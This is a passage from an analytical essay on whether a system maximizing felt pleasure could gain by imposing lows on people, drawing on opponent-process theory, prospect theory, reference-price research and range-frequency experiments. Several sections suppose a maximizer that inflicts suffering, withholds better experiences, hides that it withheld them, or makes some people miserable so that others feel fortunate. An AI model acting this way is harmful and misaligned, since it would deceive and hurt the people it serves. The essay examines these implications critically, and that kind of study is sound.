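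They suggest that this balance helps with learning, and give the example of an artificial agent learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. If the agent gets a small reward whenever it moves closer, it can ride in circles near the goal and collect the reward repeatedly. Subtracting as much for moving away as the agent gains for moving closer prevents this, because a full circle then earns nothing, like a round of thirst and drinking in the drive model.

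*Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* (Manfredi, Liu and Steele, 2026) models the b-process as a delayed and smoothed copy of the a-process, multiplied by a number *K*. Smoothing spreads a signal over time without changing its total, so *K* is the same as *k*. When Manfredi and colleagues set *K* above 1 and made the b-process last for months, ordinary events produced a long decline in mood, which they use as a model of severe depression. If *k* rose above 1 for everything, pains would lead to more pleasure than pain in total, but a good meal would make the person feel worse overall. The maximizer would have to raise *k* for one kind of pain without raising it for pleasures.

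Their simulation of a normal person also differs from Solomon's theory in that the b-process grows even when each event follows a full recovery. They produced this growth by changing the model's settings by hand and did not fit the model to data, so the simulation doesn't show that spacing out a pleasure fails to protect it.

*Behavioral Posology* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) does let *k* change with timing. It treats a repeated activity, such as using social media, like doses of a drug. Each dose gives a short pleasure and a longer, weaker low. The low grows faster than the chemical residue that causes it, so if a second dose arrives before the first has cleared, the two lows together are worse than two separate ones. A single dose has a positive total, but frequent doses have a negative total and gradually lower the set point.

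Henry and colleagues then calculated how often a person could repeat the activity before its total became negative. The limit was about once every four hours with a weak b-process, and it fell to about once every six and a half hours and then once every 21 hours as the b-process got stronger. With the strongest, even a single dose did more harm than good. They interpret the differences as guilt, reasoning that people who disapprove of what they are doing feel worse afterwards. In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) suggest using such limits to regulate how often an AI system repeats an action.

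Henry and colleagues modeled only pleasant activities. Reversing the signs in their equations would yield the policy derived above, in which pains reduce total pleasure when rare and increase it when frequent. But they chose the settings arbitrarily and have not tested the model on people, so it shows only that *k* could exceed 1.

### Has anyone found a *k* above 1?

Nobody seems to have measured *k* in units of felt pleasure. Starr measured the ducklings' distress when the mother left but not their pleasure while she was there, so his results give no ratio between the two. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, another model of drug use and mood, leaves its units unspecified because no corresponding human measurements are available. Measuring *k* would require people to report how they feel before, during and long after each of many exposures, on a scale with a true zero. Henry and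 colleagues suggest prompting people by phone several times a day. In controlled studies of relief, participants at least report the feeling itself, which a heart monitor cannot measure.

Solomon hoped to test his theory chemically. He suggested that in some cases the b-process for pain might consist of endorphins, which the drug naloxone blocks. If so, naloxone should make a sauna painful again for an experienced bather and end the exhilaration afterwards. In the results he had by 1980, naloxone made rats react more strongly to heat and people to shocks, but it did not make people report more pain from cold water. Solomon replied that the drug should have the most effect on people who are already used to the pain, since new subjects have little b-process to block.

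Later research on exercise has not settled the matter. *The Neurochemical Orchestra of the Runner's High* describes the many studies of endorphins and exercise euphoria as contradictory. According to *Effects of Exercise and Physical Activity on Anxiety*, opioid-blocking drugs weakened the pain relief that follows exercise but left the mental health benefits unchanged. But several participants in *Control and sensation of breathing during cycling exercise in hypoxia under naloxone* said they felt "bland" after cycling on naloxone. Even a clear result would only identify the chemical involved, and would not show whether the pleasure after a run is greater than the discomfort during it.

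The theory also requires repeated pain to become easier to bear, which does not always happen. Therapists treat phobias by repeatedly exposing people to what they fear, and *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* says research on such habituation grew out of this practice, though it calls the literature relatively small. But in *Pattern-induced visual discomfort and its cumulative effects revealed by pupillary measures*, people who looked repeatedly at unpleasant patterns found them more uncomfortable over time. The effect was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the first trial, and it seemed to arise only when the patterns were unpleasant enough. If stronger pains tend to build up in this way, a system that crowded them together would make each exposure more painful.

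None of the studies Solomon reviews had tested the effect of crowding pains together. In one experiment he cites, rats that had just received a shock were less frightened by a warning of another, as if a pleasant after-effect were protecting them. Solomon wrote that confirming this would require comparing shocks given close together with shocks given far apart. Starr had made that comparison for the ducklings' pleasure, and the policy of crowding pains together assumes that pain would give the same result.

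The after-effect may also harm the body. Solomon describes an experiment that exposed rats to shocks they could not fully avoid. Rats stressed for eight hours averaged a little over three stomach lesions, while rats stressed for six hours and then kept safe for two averaged more than nine. He took this as a sign that the b-process itself does damage. A maximizer would have to subtract the pain of any resulting illness from the exhilaration.

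Even if *k* exceeded 1 for some pains, the system might have better uses for the person's time. Henry and colleagues mention laughing and cuddling as pleasures with almost no opposing after-effect. If *k* is close to zero for these, a pleasure of size 10 gives a net gain of nearly 10 without the initial loss of 21, and the system can repeat it often before the after-effects build up.

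## The view that lows pay only if gains and losses are felt unevenly

In Solomon's theory, repeated pain comes to produce a net gain in pleasure because its after-effect grows. With only a moving baseline, there is no such growth, and in the simplest case the gains that follow a loss only offset it. Whether lows can raise the total then depends on how the person responds to gains and losses of different sizes. Under loss aversion, a fall below the baseline hurts more than an equal rise above it pleases, which counts against lows. Under diminishing sensitivity, each further unit of gain or loss adds less feeling than the one before, and for losses this can count in favor of lows.

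### Solving the running example

Suppose the system lowers the level of the person in the running example from 10 to 6 for one period and then restores it:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Baseline | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| Felt pleasure | −4 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

The gains keep halving, and together they approach 4, so the total approaches zero. Every other schedule can be solved the same way. Felt pleasure is the gap between level and baseline, and the baseline then moves a fraction *a* of that gap. The gap must therefore equal the baseline's movement divided by *a*:

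felt pleasure = (next baseline − baseline) / *a*

When the periods are added together, every baseline between the first and the last cancels, just as the drives did in the drive model:

total pleasure = (final baseline − first baseline) / *a*

The week of sunshine can be used to check this. The baseline began at 3 and was 5.125 after Sunday, so the total should be 2.125 divided by one half, or 4.25. The daily feelings do add up to 4.25.

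The person at the ceiling starts with a baseline of 10 and cannot end with a higher one, because the level never goes above 10. No schedule can therefore total more than zero. Leaving the person alone totals zero, and so does any series of lows that leaves enough time for the baseline to recover. If the count stopped after period 4, the total would be −0.5. Discounting also makes the low a net loss. At a factor of 0.9 per period, the low and its full recovery total about −0.73.

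A maximizer has no reason to cause lows if the person feels gains and losses equally, though without discounting it has little reason to avoid them either. But if losses are felt twice as strongly as gains, the dip subtracts 8 and the recovery adds 4, for a total of −4. If gains are felt twice as strongly as losses, the dip subtracts 4 and the recovery adds 8, for a total of +4.

The same holds for any cycle that brings the baseline back to where it started, because the gains and losses in such a cycle must be equal before weighting. If both have size *G*, and each unit of gain counts *g* and each unit of loss counts *l*, the cycle's total is (*g* − *l*) × *G*. When losses count more than gains, this total is negative, and it falls further as *G* grows.

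When gains count more than losses, the system would go beyond a mild dip, because larger swings add more to total pleasure. If it alternated the level between 0 and 10, the losses and gains would each settle at about 6.67. With gains counted double, each pair of periods would then add about 6.67 to total pleasure, for as long as the system kept cutting the level back to 0.

### Why a steady level does at least as well

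A more general argument, which doesn't assume straight lines, shows that cycles can't increase total pleasure if felt pleasure is concave in the level and the baseline together. A quantity is concave if its value at an average of several points is at least as high as the average of its values at those points. On a graph, a concave curve is straight or bends downward.

Suppose a schedule repeats, and in every period the baseline moves by the same fraction of the gap between it and the current level. The baseline ends each cycle where it began, so its movements add up to zero, and so do the gaps. The average baseline over the cycle therefore equals the average level. By concavity, the average pleasure over the cycle is no higher than the pleasure of one period with both the level and the baseline at that average. A person who always lives at the average level gets used to it, so they have that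 pleasure in every period. A steady life at the average level is therefore at least as good as the cycle.

When the level alternates between 0 and 10, for example, it averages 5, and so does the baseline, which alternates between about 6.67 and 3.33. With losses doubled, each pair of periods totals about −6.67, while a steady level of 5 would feel neutral. A steady level of 10 would also feel neutral, and the person in the running example already has it, so moving them would not increase total pleasure. If a fully adapted person still gets some pleasure from a high level, as Frederick and Loewenstein suggest for certain experiences, staying at 10 is strictly better.

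Discounting makes the comparison less favorable to a cycle with lows. The person starts with a baseline of 10, and discounting gives the most weight to the early periods, so the weighted average baseline is at or above the weighted average level.

Linear loss aversion keeps the graph of felt pleasure concave, since the line is steeper below the baseline than above it. Diminishing sensitivity to gains is also consistent with concavity. A repeating cycle can produce more total pleasure than a steady level only where concavity fails. Concavity fails if gains near the baseline are felt more strongly than equal losses, if each further unit of loss hurts less than the last, or if large gains please more than proportionally to their size.

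Roels (2019), in *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, modeled customers' satisfaction with events such as concerts, museum tours and dental procedures using a moving baseline. The provider chooses the order of a fixed set of activities. Roels proved that the best order runs from worst to best if customers adapt completely to each activity, are loss-averse, and get no more pleasure from two gains together than from the same gains separately. A dip in the middle would hurt more than the later rise would please.

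The answer can change if customers forget. Roels assumes that satisfaction at the end of an event gives more weight to recent feelings. It can then be best to start well, dip, and finish strongly, because the customer has partly forgotten the dip by the end. The running example shows this effect even with straight lines. Suppose each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it. If the period of the dip has a weight of 1, the dip counts for 4 and the recovery for 5. A system that maximized remembered pleasure would therefore cause the dip, while one that maximized cumulative pleasure would have no reason to.

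### One large loss and many small gains

Diminishing sensitivity to losses is the most serious challenge to the averaging argument, because many psychologists and economists accept it. It is part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. In that theory, the graph of value against gains and losses is S-shaped, steepest near the baseline and flatter in both directions, so losing $10 instead of nothing matters more than losing $1,010 instead of $1,000.

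Under such a curve, a system can reduce the pain of losses by combining them and increase the pleasure of gains by splitting them up. Suppose the strength of a feeling is the square root of the change from the last period's level, doubled for losses. The system drops the person from 10 to 1 at once, then raises the level by 1 in each of the next nine periods. The fall causes 2 × √9, or 6, units of pain. Each rise gives √1, or 1, unit of pleasure, so the nine rises give 9. The person ends at the original level with 3 more units of pleasure than pain, despite feeling losses twice as strongly.

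The order is essential. If the system lowered the level gradually and restored it all at once, nine small falls would subtract 18 and the one large rise would add only 3, for a total of −15. The number of steps matters too. With losses doubled, a single fall reversed in four equal rises only breaks even, while more than four equal rises produce a net gain. If the system can use the whole range from 10 to 0, the best schedule of this kind drops the level to 0 at once and restores it in 18 equal steps, for an average of about 0.37 per period.

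When the baseline moves gradually, the system doesn't need to restore things in stages. In the original dip from 10 to 6, the recovery produces a series of shrinking gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. Their square roots add up to about 4.83, while the dip subtracts 2 × √4, or 4. One bad period followed by an immediate return to normal therefore adds about 0.83 to total pleasure.

This explains Baucells and Sarin's result that the best plan can include periods with no consumption. They use the square root in their numerical examples and multiply losses by 2.25. Once a consumer is below the baseline, sinking further adds relatively little displeasure, so it is best to take as much loss as possible in a few periods. Because their budget is fixed, going without in one period also leaves more to spend in another. The system in the running example has one less reason to withhold things, because it saves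 nothing by doing so.

Studies of investors support the link between this behavior and the shape of the curve. *Optimal consumption with loss aversion and reference to past spending maximum* (2021) considers an investor who compares current spending with a fraction of their past peak. It concludes that an investor with an S-shaped curve should spend either nothing or more than that fraction. *Consumption-investment decisions with endogenous reference point and drawdown constraint* (2022) replaces the S-shape with a concave curve, and the investor's best spending then varies continuously.

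### How much curvature would it take?

The square root is a convenient example, but it greatly exaggerates the pleasure of tiny improvements. It counts a gain of 0.01 as 0.1 units of pleasure, ten times its size. If the system split the recovery from 1 to 10 into 900 steps of 0.01, those steps would produce 90 units of pleasure, compared with the 6 lost in the fall. Splitting the recovery further would raise the total without limit, even though no one could feel most of the steps.

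The net gain from the simple dip depends on the same exaggeration. The total becomes positive only in the seventh period, when a gap of 0.0625 counts as 0.25 units of pleasure. If the person did not notice gaps smaller than 0.1, the total would end just below zero.

The gradual recovery also works best if the person gets used to the fall immediately. If the baseline moves only halfway each period, the fall from 10 to 1 keeps hurting for two more periods, while the level rises to 2 and then 3. The net gain over the whole recovery shrinks from 3 to about 0.7.

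Tversky and Kahneman estimated a much gentler curve in 1992. They found that value follows gains and losses raised to the power 0.88, with losses multiplied by 2.25. At a power of 1, the curve would be a straight line. For one fall equal to *n* small rises, the schedule is profitable only if:

*n* > 2.25 × *n*^0.88

This requires *n*^0.12 to be greater than 2.25, which happens when *n* is above about 860. At one improvement per day, it would take more than two years of tiny improvements to make up for one fall.

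Even then, the benefit would be small. Using the full range from 0 to 10, the best schedule of this kind has about 2,500 steps and yields less than a thousandth of a unit of pleasure per period. It also keeps the person at an average level of 5 instead of 10. If someone who was fully used to their circumstances still got as little as 0.0002 units of pleasure from each unit of their level, staying at the ceiling would be better. Under the square root, the threshold is about 0.075, so a modest lasting enjoyment would make the ceiling better there too.

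These numbers come from choices between gambles for money and may not describe felt pleasure. Whether people feel losses more strongly than gains has to be measured. But the comparison shows that loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity have to be weighed together. The maximizer has almost no reason to impose a large loss on someone who is only slightly less sensitive to large losses than to small ones.

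### The opposite cycle

If people feel large changes more than in proportion to their size, the best cycle is reversed. A post on "utility engines" by the blog EFAVDB models this case by assuming that happiness depends on how fast a person's consumption is changing. One part of happiness is proportional to the rate of change, and a second part grows with its square. Both are positive when consumption rises and negative when it falls.

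Over a full cycle, the proportional part cancels, as in the running example, so only the squared part can produce a net gain. The system should therefore spread the decline evenly over the available time and make the recovery as sudden as possible. In an invented example with a total fall of 9, nine equal steps down subtract 9 from total pleasure, and one jump back adds 81. Doubling the weight of losses raises the amount subtracted to only 18. EFAVDB compares this with the way people treat themselves to chocolates or vacations, but notes that in the model's best pattern, the person's life gets steadily worse between jumps rather than staying level.

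Plato's account of perfume in the *Timaeus* has the same structure as the EFAVDB model, except that the decline causes no suffering. In the EFAVDB model, the person feels every part of the decline, if only slightly.

The model's main weakness is that its recommended policy depends on making the upward change in consumption as abrupt as possible, even though EFAVDB describes the formula as an expansion valid for small changes. A squared term may describe how a slight improvement differs from a somewhat larger one, but it gives little reason to think that a very large jump would be enormously pleasant.

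The two sawtooth cycles give opposite verdicts on ordinary life. EFAVDB observes that progress tends to be gradual and setbacks sudden, and calls this the worst possible pattern. Under the square root, it is the best pattern. The single dip from 10 to 6 shows how much the result depends on the assumed curve:

| How the person feels each change | Dip | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | −4 | +4 | 0 |
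| In proportion, losses doubled | −8 | +4 | −4 |
| In proportion, gains doubled | −4 | +8 | +4 |
| Square root, losses doubled | −4 | +4.83 | +0.83 |
| Power of 0.88, losses × 2.25 | −7.62 | +4.03 | −3.59 |
| Square | −16 | +5.33 | −10.67 |

A system that assumed the wrong curve could do considerable harm. If it expected large changes to feel disproportionately strong, it would choose a slow decline and a sudden recovery. For someone whose feelings followed the square root, with losses doubled, that schedule would produce the −15 calculated above.

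### What sellers do with a moving baseline

Marketing researchers have studied a closely related problem since the 1990s. Shoppers come to expect a certain price for a product, called the reference price, and compare the current price with it. A discount attracts buyers today but lowers the reference price, so the usual price looks expensive afterwards. The seller must decide whether to keep the price constant or alternate between high and low prices.

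Chen, Hu and Hu set out a standard version in *Efficient Algorithms for Dynamic Pricing Problem with Reference Price Effect*. The reference price moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new price, like the baseline in the running example. Sales depend on the price and on the gap between it and the reference price. Buyers are loss-averse if a price above the reference reduces sales by more than an equal discount increases them, and gain-seeking if the discount has the larger effect. A low price corresponds to a high level in the running example, so a period of high prices followed by a discount resembles deprivation followed by relief.

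In 1995, the marketing researcher Eric Greenleaf found by numerical calculation that a single seller's best policy could be a repeating cycle of prices. Kopalle, Rao and Assunção (1996), in *Asymmetric Reference Price Effects and Dynamic Pricing Policies*, then proved that a single seller should cycle prices if all buyers are gain-seeking and keep the price constant if all are loss-averse. With this kind of reference price, they reached the same conclusions for a retailer with several brands and for competing manufacturers. Popescu and Wu (2007), in *Dynamic Pricing Strategies with Reference Effects*, extended the single-seller result to a very general class of buyers. If buyers are loss-averse, the best prices settle at a constant level, and the range of prices at which they may settle is wider when buyers are more loss-averse.

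Gain-seeking buyers have proved harder to analyze. Hu, Chen and Hu (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing with Gain-Seeking Reference Price Effects*, found that the best prices may follow no simple pattern, and that even a seller who considers only the current period can produce complicated price movements. They proved that in one special case the seller should start with a high price, lower it in stages and then repeat the cycle. The buyer then experiences a sudden loss followed by a series of gains, the same order as in the square-root example.

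Bondarev and Chenavaz (2026) cast some doubt on the link between gain-seeking and cycles. Their paper, *Dynamic pricing with asymmetric reference price effects in a piecewise-smooth system*, treats the moment when the price crosses the reference price as a switch between two sets of rules. For loss-averse buyers, they again find constant prices. Many such prices are possible, and the buyers' initial expectations can lock the seller into one of them. For gain-seeking buyers, they find that prices move toward one of two constant levels, depending on the initial reference price, and do not cycle.

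The results for loss-averse buyers are therefore more secure than those for gain-seeking buyers. They also apply better to pleasure, because the averaging argument leads directly to the same conclusion. The results for gain-seeking buyers apply less well because a seller maximizes price multiplied by sales, whereas a cumulative-pleasure maximizer maximizes the sum of feelings.

Suppose that a seller alternates between prices of 4 and 6, and that buyers compare each price with the last one. Each unit below the last price adds one sale, and each unit above it removes one. At 4, the comparison adds two sales worth 4 each, or 8. At 6, it removes two sales worth 6 each, or 12. The seller loses 4 per cycle, although the buyers' comparisons of +2 and −2 cancel exactly. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep prices steady even when buyers treat gains and losses equally, while a cumulative-pleasure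 maximizer that doesn't discount would be indifferent.

The difference also affects how large a swing each would choose. This cycle breaks even only if gains count 1.5 times as much as losses, whereas with prices of 4.9 and 5.1 a ratio of about 1.04 would be enough. A seller whose buyers respond slightly more to gains than to losses should therefore use small price changes. A pleasure maximizer with the same slight advantage would use the largest swings available, because its net pleasure rises in proportion to their size.

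Sellers also leave most of the displeasure out of their calculations. The seller loses nothing when a customer resents a high price but pays it anyway, and full-price weeks can be the most profitable. The maximizer has to subtract that resentment. It also has to count the pleasure of a customer who finds a sale on something they would have bought anyway, which earns the seller nothing.

Another difficulty is that sales figures measure how a whole market behaves, not how individual buyers feel. Hu and Nasiry (2018), in *Are Markets with Loss-Averse Consumers More Sensitive to Losses?*, argue that total demand may not be loss-averse even when individual buyers are. A sponsored article in the South China Morning Post explains their reasoning with buyers who feel gains and losses equally. If most of them are bargain hunters, a discount brings in more customers than an equal surcharge drives away,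 so the market as a whole looks gain-seeking. A shop could then profit from price cycles even though no customer enjoys a discount more than they dislike an equal surcharge.

People in real groups also differ in how they feel gains and losses. Kopalle and colleagues found that, for reasonable values of the other quantities, price cycles could be best even when only a small share of buyers were gain-seeking. A system that had to give everyone the same schedule could face a similar choice. Suppose a dip gives one person in five a net gain of 10 units of pleasure and each of the others a net loss of 2. The total would rise by 2 for every five people, so the system would put everyone through the dip. If it could treat people separately, it would have no reason to impose the dip on the other four.

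### Baselines with a different memory

The averaging argument assumes that the baseline moves by the same fraction of the gap each period. Other kinds of memory can change the answer, and pricing research has explored two of them.

In the first, people compare the present with the best thing they have had recently. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025) studied this possibility in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* while designing a coupon system for a large online retailer. Among customers who received random discounts, the best recent offer predicted purchases better than the average of recent offers. The researchers also proved that if customers remember the best offer from a fixed number of days, and buy less when that offer was good, a seller can always do best with a cycle of offers. Each offer that is worse than the one before lasts as many days as customers remember, so that they forget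 the better one, and each offer that is better than the one before lasts one day. With a memory of three days, for example, customers might get 15 percent off for three days, 12 percent for three days and 20 percent for one.

This apparently strong support for long periods of deprivation with brief rewards depends on what the seller earns from poor offers. If a person felt the difference between their level and the best of the last three levels, a repeating cycle of three periods at 0 and one at 10 would feel like −10, −10, −10 and +10, for a total of −20, because each good period would make the next three feel worse. When gains and losses are felt in proportion, this kind of baseline makes repeated lows worse than in the running example.

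The second kind of memory is more favorable to lows. Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, assume that the reference price is the average of all past prices, with old prices counting as much as recent ones. They show that starting with high prices and lowering them over time is optimal or close to it, even if buyers are loss-averse. A fixed price can do much worse, and the difference can keep growing as long as the seller stays in business.

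A similar result holds for felt pleasure, even if the person feels gains and losses equally. Suppose someone's baseline is the average of every year of their life, and the system imposes a loss of 1 unit in year 20. The person feels a loss of 1 unit that year, and the average is permanently lower afterward, though by less each year. If the level otherwise stays constant, the person feels a gain of 1/21 the next year, then 1/22, then 1/23. These gains add up to the original loss by about year 55, and after that the low has increased the person's total felt pleasure. The averaging argument doesn't apply, because the baseline moves less each year and the low happens only once.

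Later lows take longer to break even. A low in year 40 would not break even until about year 110. If losses hurt twice as much, a low in year 10 would break even at about year 77, and one in year 20 at about year 151. A maximizer with this model would therefore concentrate any hardship at the beginning of life, when there is little past to average and a long future to enjoy the comparison.

It is doubtful that a person's baseline works this way. Agrawal and Tang justify their assumption by pointing to websites that display a product's price history, so that shoppers do not have to remember it. People have no such record of how good their lunches or their company used to be, and the usual model of adaptation gives recent experience the most weight. A single low would also hardly move the average for someone who has already spent a long time at the ceiling.

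## The view that one rare extreme low improves everything else by comparison

The psychologist Allen Parducci argued that the best and worst experiences people have had shape how everything in between feels. In his range-frequency theory, people judge an experience against all the comparable experiences they have in mind, rather than against a single baseline that shifts with recent ones. One terrible experience hardly changes the average of a long life, but it can immediately become the worst a person remembers. It could then make many ordinary experiences more pleasant for as long as the person remembered it.

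### How one low could raise the average

Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes each judgment as a compromise between two comparisons:

judgment = *w* × position in the range + (1 − *w*) × rank

An experience's position in the range is where it falls on a scale from the worst in the set, at 0, to the best, at 1. Its rank is its place in the order from worst to best, also scaled from 0 to 1, with tied experiences sharing the average of their places. The number *w* sets how much position counts, and estimates of *w* are often close to one half. A judgment of 0.5 is neutral.

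Ranks always average one half, because one experience can move up the order only if another moves down. Only the range term can raise the average judgment, and Parducci derives a formula for it:

average judgment = 0.5 + *w* × (average level − midpoint) / range

The range is the distance between the worst and best levels, and the midpoint is halfway between them. The average judgment is above neutral when the average level is above the midpoint, which happens when most experiences are near the top and a few are far below.

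Suppose *w* is 0.5 and a person has five experiences at a level of 8 and five at 10. The average level and the midpoint of the range are both 9, so the average judgment is 0.50. If the system replaces one of the 8s with a 0, the average level falls to 8.2, but the midpoint falls to 5 and the range grows from 2 points to 10. The average judgment rises to 0.66, even though the only experience that changed got much worse.

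The whole gain comes from the remaining 8s, which used to be the worst experiences in the set:

| Level of the replaced experience | 8 (no change) | 6 | 0 | −90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of that experience | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judgment of each other 8 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Judgment of each 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average judgment | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

A maximizer acting on this theory would provide many experiences near the top and a rare terrible one, and would make sure the person remembered the terrible one. Statisticians call such a distribution negatively skewed, and the subtitle of Parducci's article *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968) proposes that happiness is a distribution of this kind. The low has to be rare because a second 0 would not extend the range any further. Replacing a second 8 with a 0 would therefore lower the average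 from 0.66 to 0.62.

The formula gives no result for the person at the ceiling in the running example if all their experiences are at 10, because there is no range. If we assume they feel neutral, as in the moving-baseline model, replacing one experience in ten with a 0 would raise their average judgment from 0.50 to 0.70.

The table also shows that the theory is least believable about suffering. The worst experience always gets a judgment of 0, whether it is a dull afternoon or a day of torture. Making it worse leaves that judgment at 0 and slightly raises the judgments of the other experiences, so the system would choose the most extreme low available.

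The low may not be worthwhile if its pain also counts in its own right. Measured from neutral, the ten experiences total 0 before the change and 1.6 after it, so an additional 1.6 units of pain would cancel the gain. But if the person compares a thousand experiences with the same low, half of them at 10 and nearly all the rest at 8, the gain is about 200 units. The amount of pain the policy could justify therefore depends on how long the person keeps comparing other experiences with the low.

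### The rare delight that is better left out

Parducci gave similar advice about the other end of the range. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) explain in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* that the theory implies people should avoid a wonderful experience they can have only once, because everyday life will seem worse afterwards. By their account, Parducci recommends a life in which the best experiences are modest but regular, and the worst, which are unavoidable, are rare. This advice is about living with lows and does not recommend creating them.

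Suppose the system could replace one of the 10s in the improved schedule with an experience at 20. The average level would rise from 8.2 to 9.2, but the average judgment would fall from 0.66 to 0.48. A maximizer would therefore withhold the better experience, and nobody would suffer from this unless they knew they had missed it.

People don't choose a rare extreme low for themselves. Smith, Diener and Wedell, in *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness*, describe a 1975 study in which the psychologist Philip Brickman asked people to spread an imaginary $120 over 24 days. Most preferred to spend little on most days and a lot on a few, and nobody chose to spend a lot on most days and little on a few. Yet people in a separate experiment, who judged finished budgets, gave that second pattern the higher ratings. Parducci built the same conflict into a computer game whose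 players earn points for the happiness of a traveling salesman. They can send him to neighborhoods where he earns more but enjoys it less, and they do so more often the longer they play.

Smith and colleagues suggest that people who compare two budgets judge both against the same range, so an ordinary day in one looks poor beside a splurge in the other. If so, leaving out the best experience works only while the person doesn't think about it, so a maximizer would have a reason to hide that it could have provided that experience.

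### Experiments on payments, tips and salaries

In Parducci's best-known experiment, people turned over one of three cards, won the number of cents printed on it and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. All three cards had the same value, so the choice made no difference. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, while the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per card, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With *w* at 0.5, the theory had predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

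Parducci found the same pattern in experiments on the size of squares, the number of dots and the sweetness of drinks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average ratings were 0.06 to 0.28 higher for the negatively skewed sets. The smallest difference was in ratings of how pleasant faces looked, one of the few measures that involved pleasure.

Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, repeated the card experiment with 40 students, who each received 69 payments. Students whose payments were mostly near the top of the range gave an average rating of 4.49, compared with 3.77 for the others. But the two groups were equally satisfied with the reward as a whole. They had all received five candies, and may have been rating those. In a second experiment, 84 students earned real money and gave only an overall rating at the end. Those whose payments were mostly near the top gave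 a rating of 5.31, compared with 4.29 for the others, although the totals were again equal.

Smith and colleagues found smaller differences when they asked 158 students to imagine receiving a series of test scores or tips. For sets with the same average, the mean rating on an 11-point scale was 6.41 with negative skew and 5.88 with positive skew. Rank had a weight of 0.71 in the students' judgments, and position in the range had a weight of 0.29. With these weights, the low in the worked example would raise the average judgment only to 0.59.

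The students gave similar answers when the scores or tips belonged to a group of people, with averages of 6.32 and 5.58. This suggests that if people compare themselves with one another, the arithmetic that supports one terrible experience in ten also supports a disturbing variation on the policy, in which one person in ten is made miserable so that the others feel fortunate.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a rare low. In the card experiment, the happier group had both a lower worst payment and a lower best payment, so the benefit could have come from leaving out the rare 27 cents. Birnbaum and Rouvere separated the two effects by showing people the salaries of 19 equally qualified employees doing the same job and asking how satisfied they would be with each. The lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was either $52,000 or $70,000. Thirteen salaries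 in between appeared in every version and kept the same ranks. In the main group of 500 people, these salaries got higher ratings when the lowest salary was $26,000 and lower ratings when the highest was $70,000. Both effects were smaller than the simple formula predicted.

Birnbaum and Rouvere's other experiment tested whether a salary's rank affects how people rate it. Earlier studies had concluded that satisfaction with pay depends largely on where a person's income ranks, but a 2021 study found no significant effect. Birnbaum and Rouvere recruited 325 people and changed how 22 salaries clustered between the same two extremes. Among the 221 people in the main analysis, a $46,000 salary got a higher rating when it ranked 14th from the bottom than when it ranked 9th.

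Evidence that people judge by rank counts against the usefulness of lows, because no schedule can raise the average rank. When Tripp and Brown fitted the theory to 37 students individually, eight seemed to use rank alone, so a rare terrible payment would not have raised those students' average. In another comparison, a simple average baseline fitted 16 of the 37 better than Parducci's compromise did.

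### Do the ratings measure feelings?

All these experiments recorded ratings, and people may give different ratings without feeling any different. Someone who has just seen a salary of $26,000 may reserve the lowest rating for it and rate the other salaries higher. Birnbaum and Rouvere mention a case in which one group gave the number 9 a higher rating for size than another group gave 221, though presumably nobody in either group believed that 9 was larger.

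The theory's success with squares and dots makes this worry more serious. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) tested the theory with dot patterns. Students rated the same pattern as darker when most of the other patterns were light, as the theory predicts. Other students judged how much two patterns differed in darkness. If the surrounding patterns had changed how dark each one looked, they should also have changed which differences seemed largest. They did not, so Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the context had affected only how students turned their impressions into ratings.

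When students instead compared the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles, the surrounding patterns did affect the values they compared. This partly answers the objection, since people often have to compare pleasures of different kinds. But Mellers and Birnbaum explained the effect by supposing that people first place the pattern among other patterns and the circle among other circles, and then compare the two positions. People could do this without any pattern looking darker to them.

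Other replies appeal to preferences. In *Categorization reduces the effect of context on hedonic preference*, Zellner, Mattingly and Parker found that people's preferences among moderately pleasant things became weaker after they encountered things they liked very much, as range-frequency theory predicts. In *Utility versus pleasure*, Parducci (2011) cites studies in which changing the range of options reversed people's choices, which is hard to explain by how people use a rating scale. But choices show what people want rather than what they enjoy, which is what a maximizer of pleasure needs to know. Parducci acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether ratings of pleasantness show how much pleasure people experience.

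The problem may be worse for comparisons between people with very different lives. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2016) jointly tested the assumptions that happiness follows a bell curve and that disabled and non-disabled people report it in the same way. They found that at least one of these assumptions is false. If a hard experience changes how someone reports happiness, we can't tell from their later ratings whether the experience was worthwhile.

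### Does anyone have to suffer the low?

Even if comparison does change feelings, the theory requires only that the person have the low in mind. Smith and colleagues define the range by the best and worst events a person considers at the time, including imagined ones. Their students had received none of the scores or tips they judged, and the people in Birnbaum and Rouvere's study had never earned $26,000 at the imaginary company, yet the low changed their ratings. The participants were only predicting how they would feel, but the same kind of evidence supports the range effect itself.

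Memories can also serve. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, describe an experiment in which people recalled three good or three bad events and then rated their current lives from 1 to 11:

| Events recalled | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| At least five years old | 7.5 | 8.5 |

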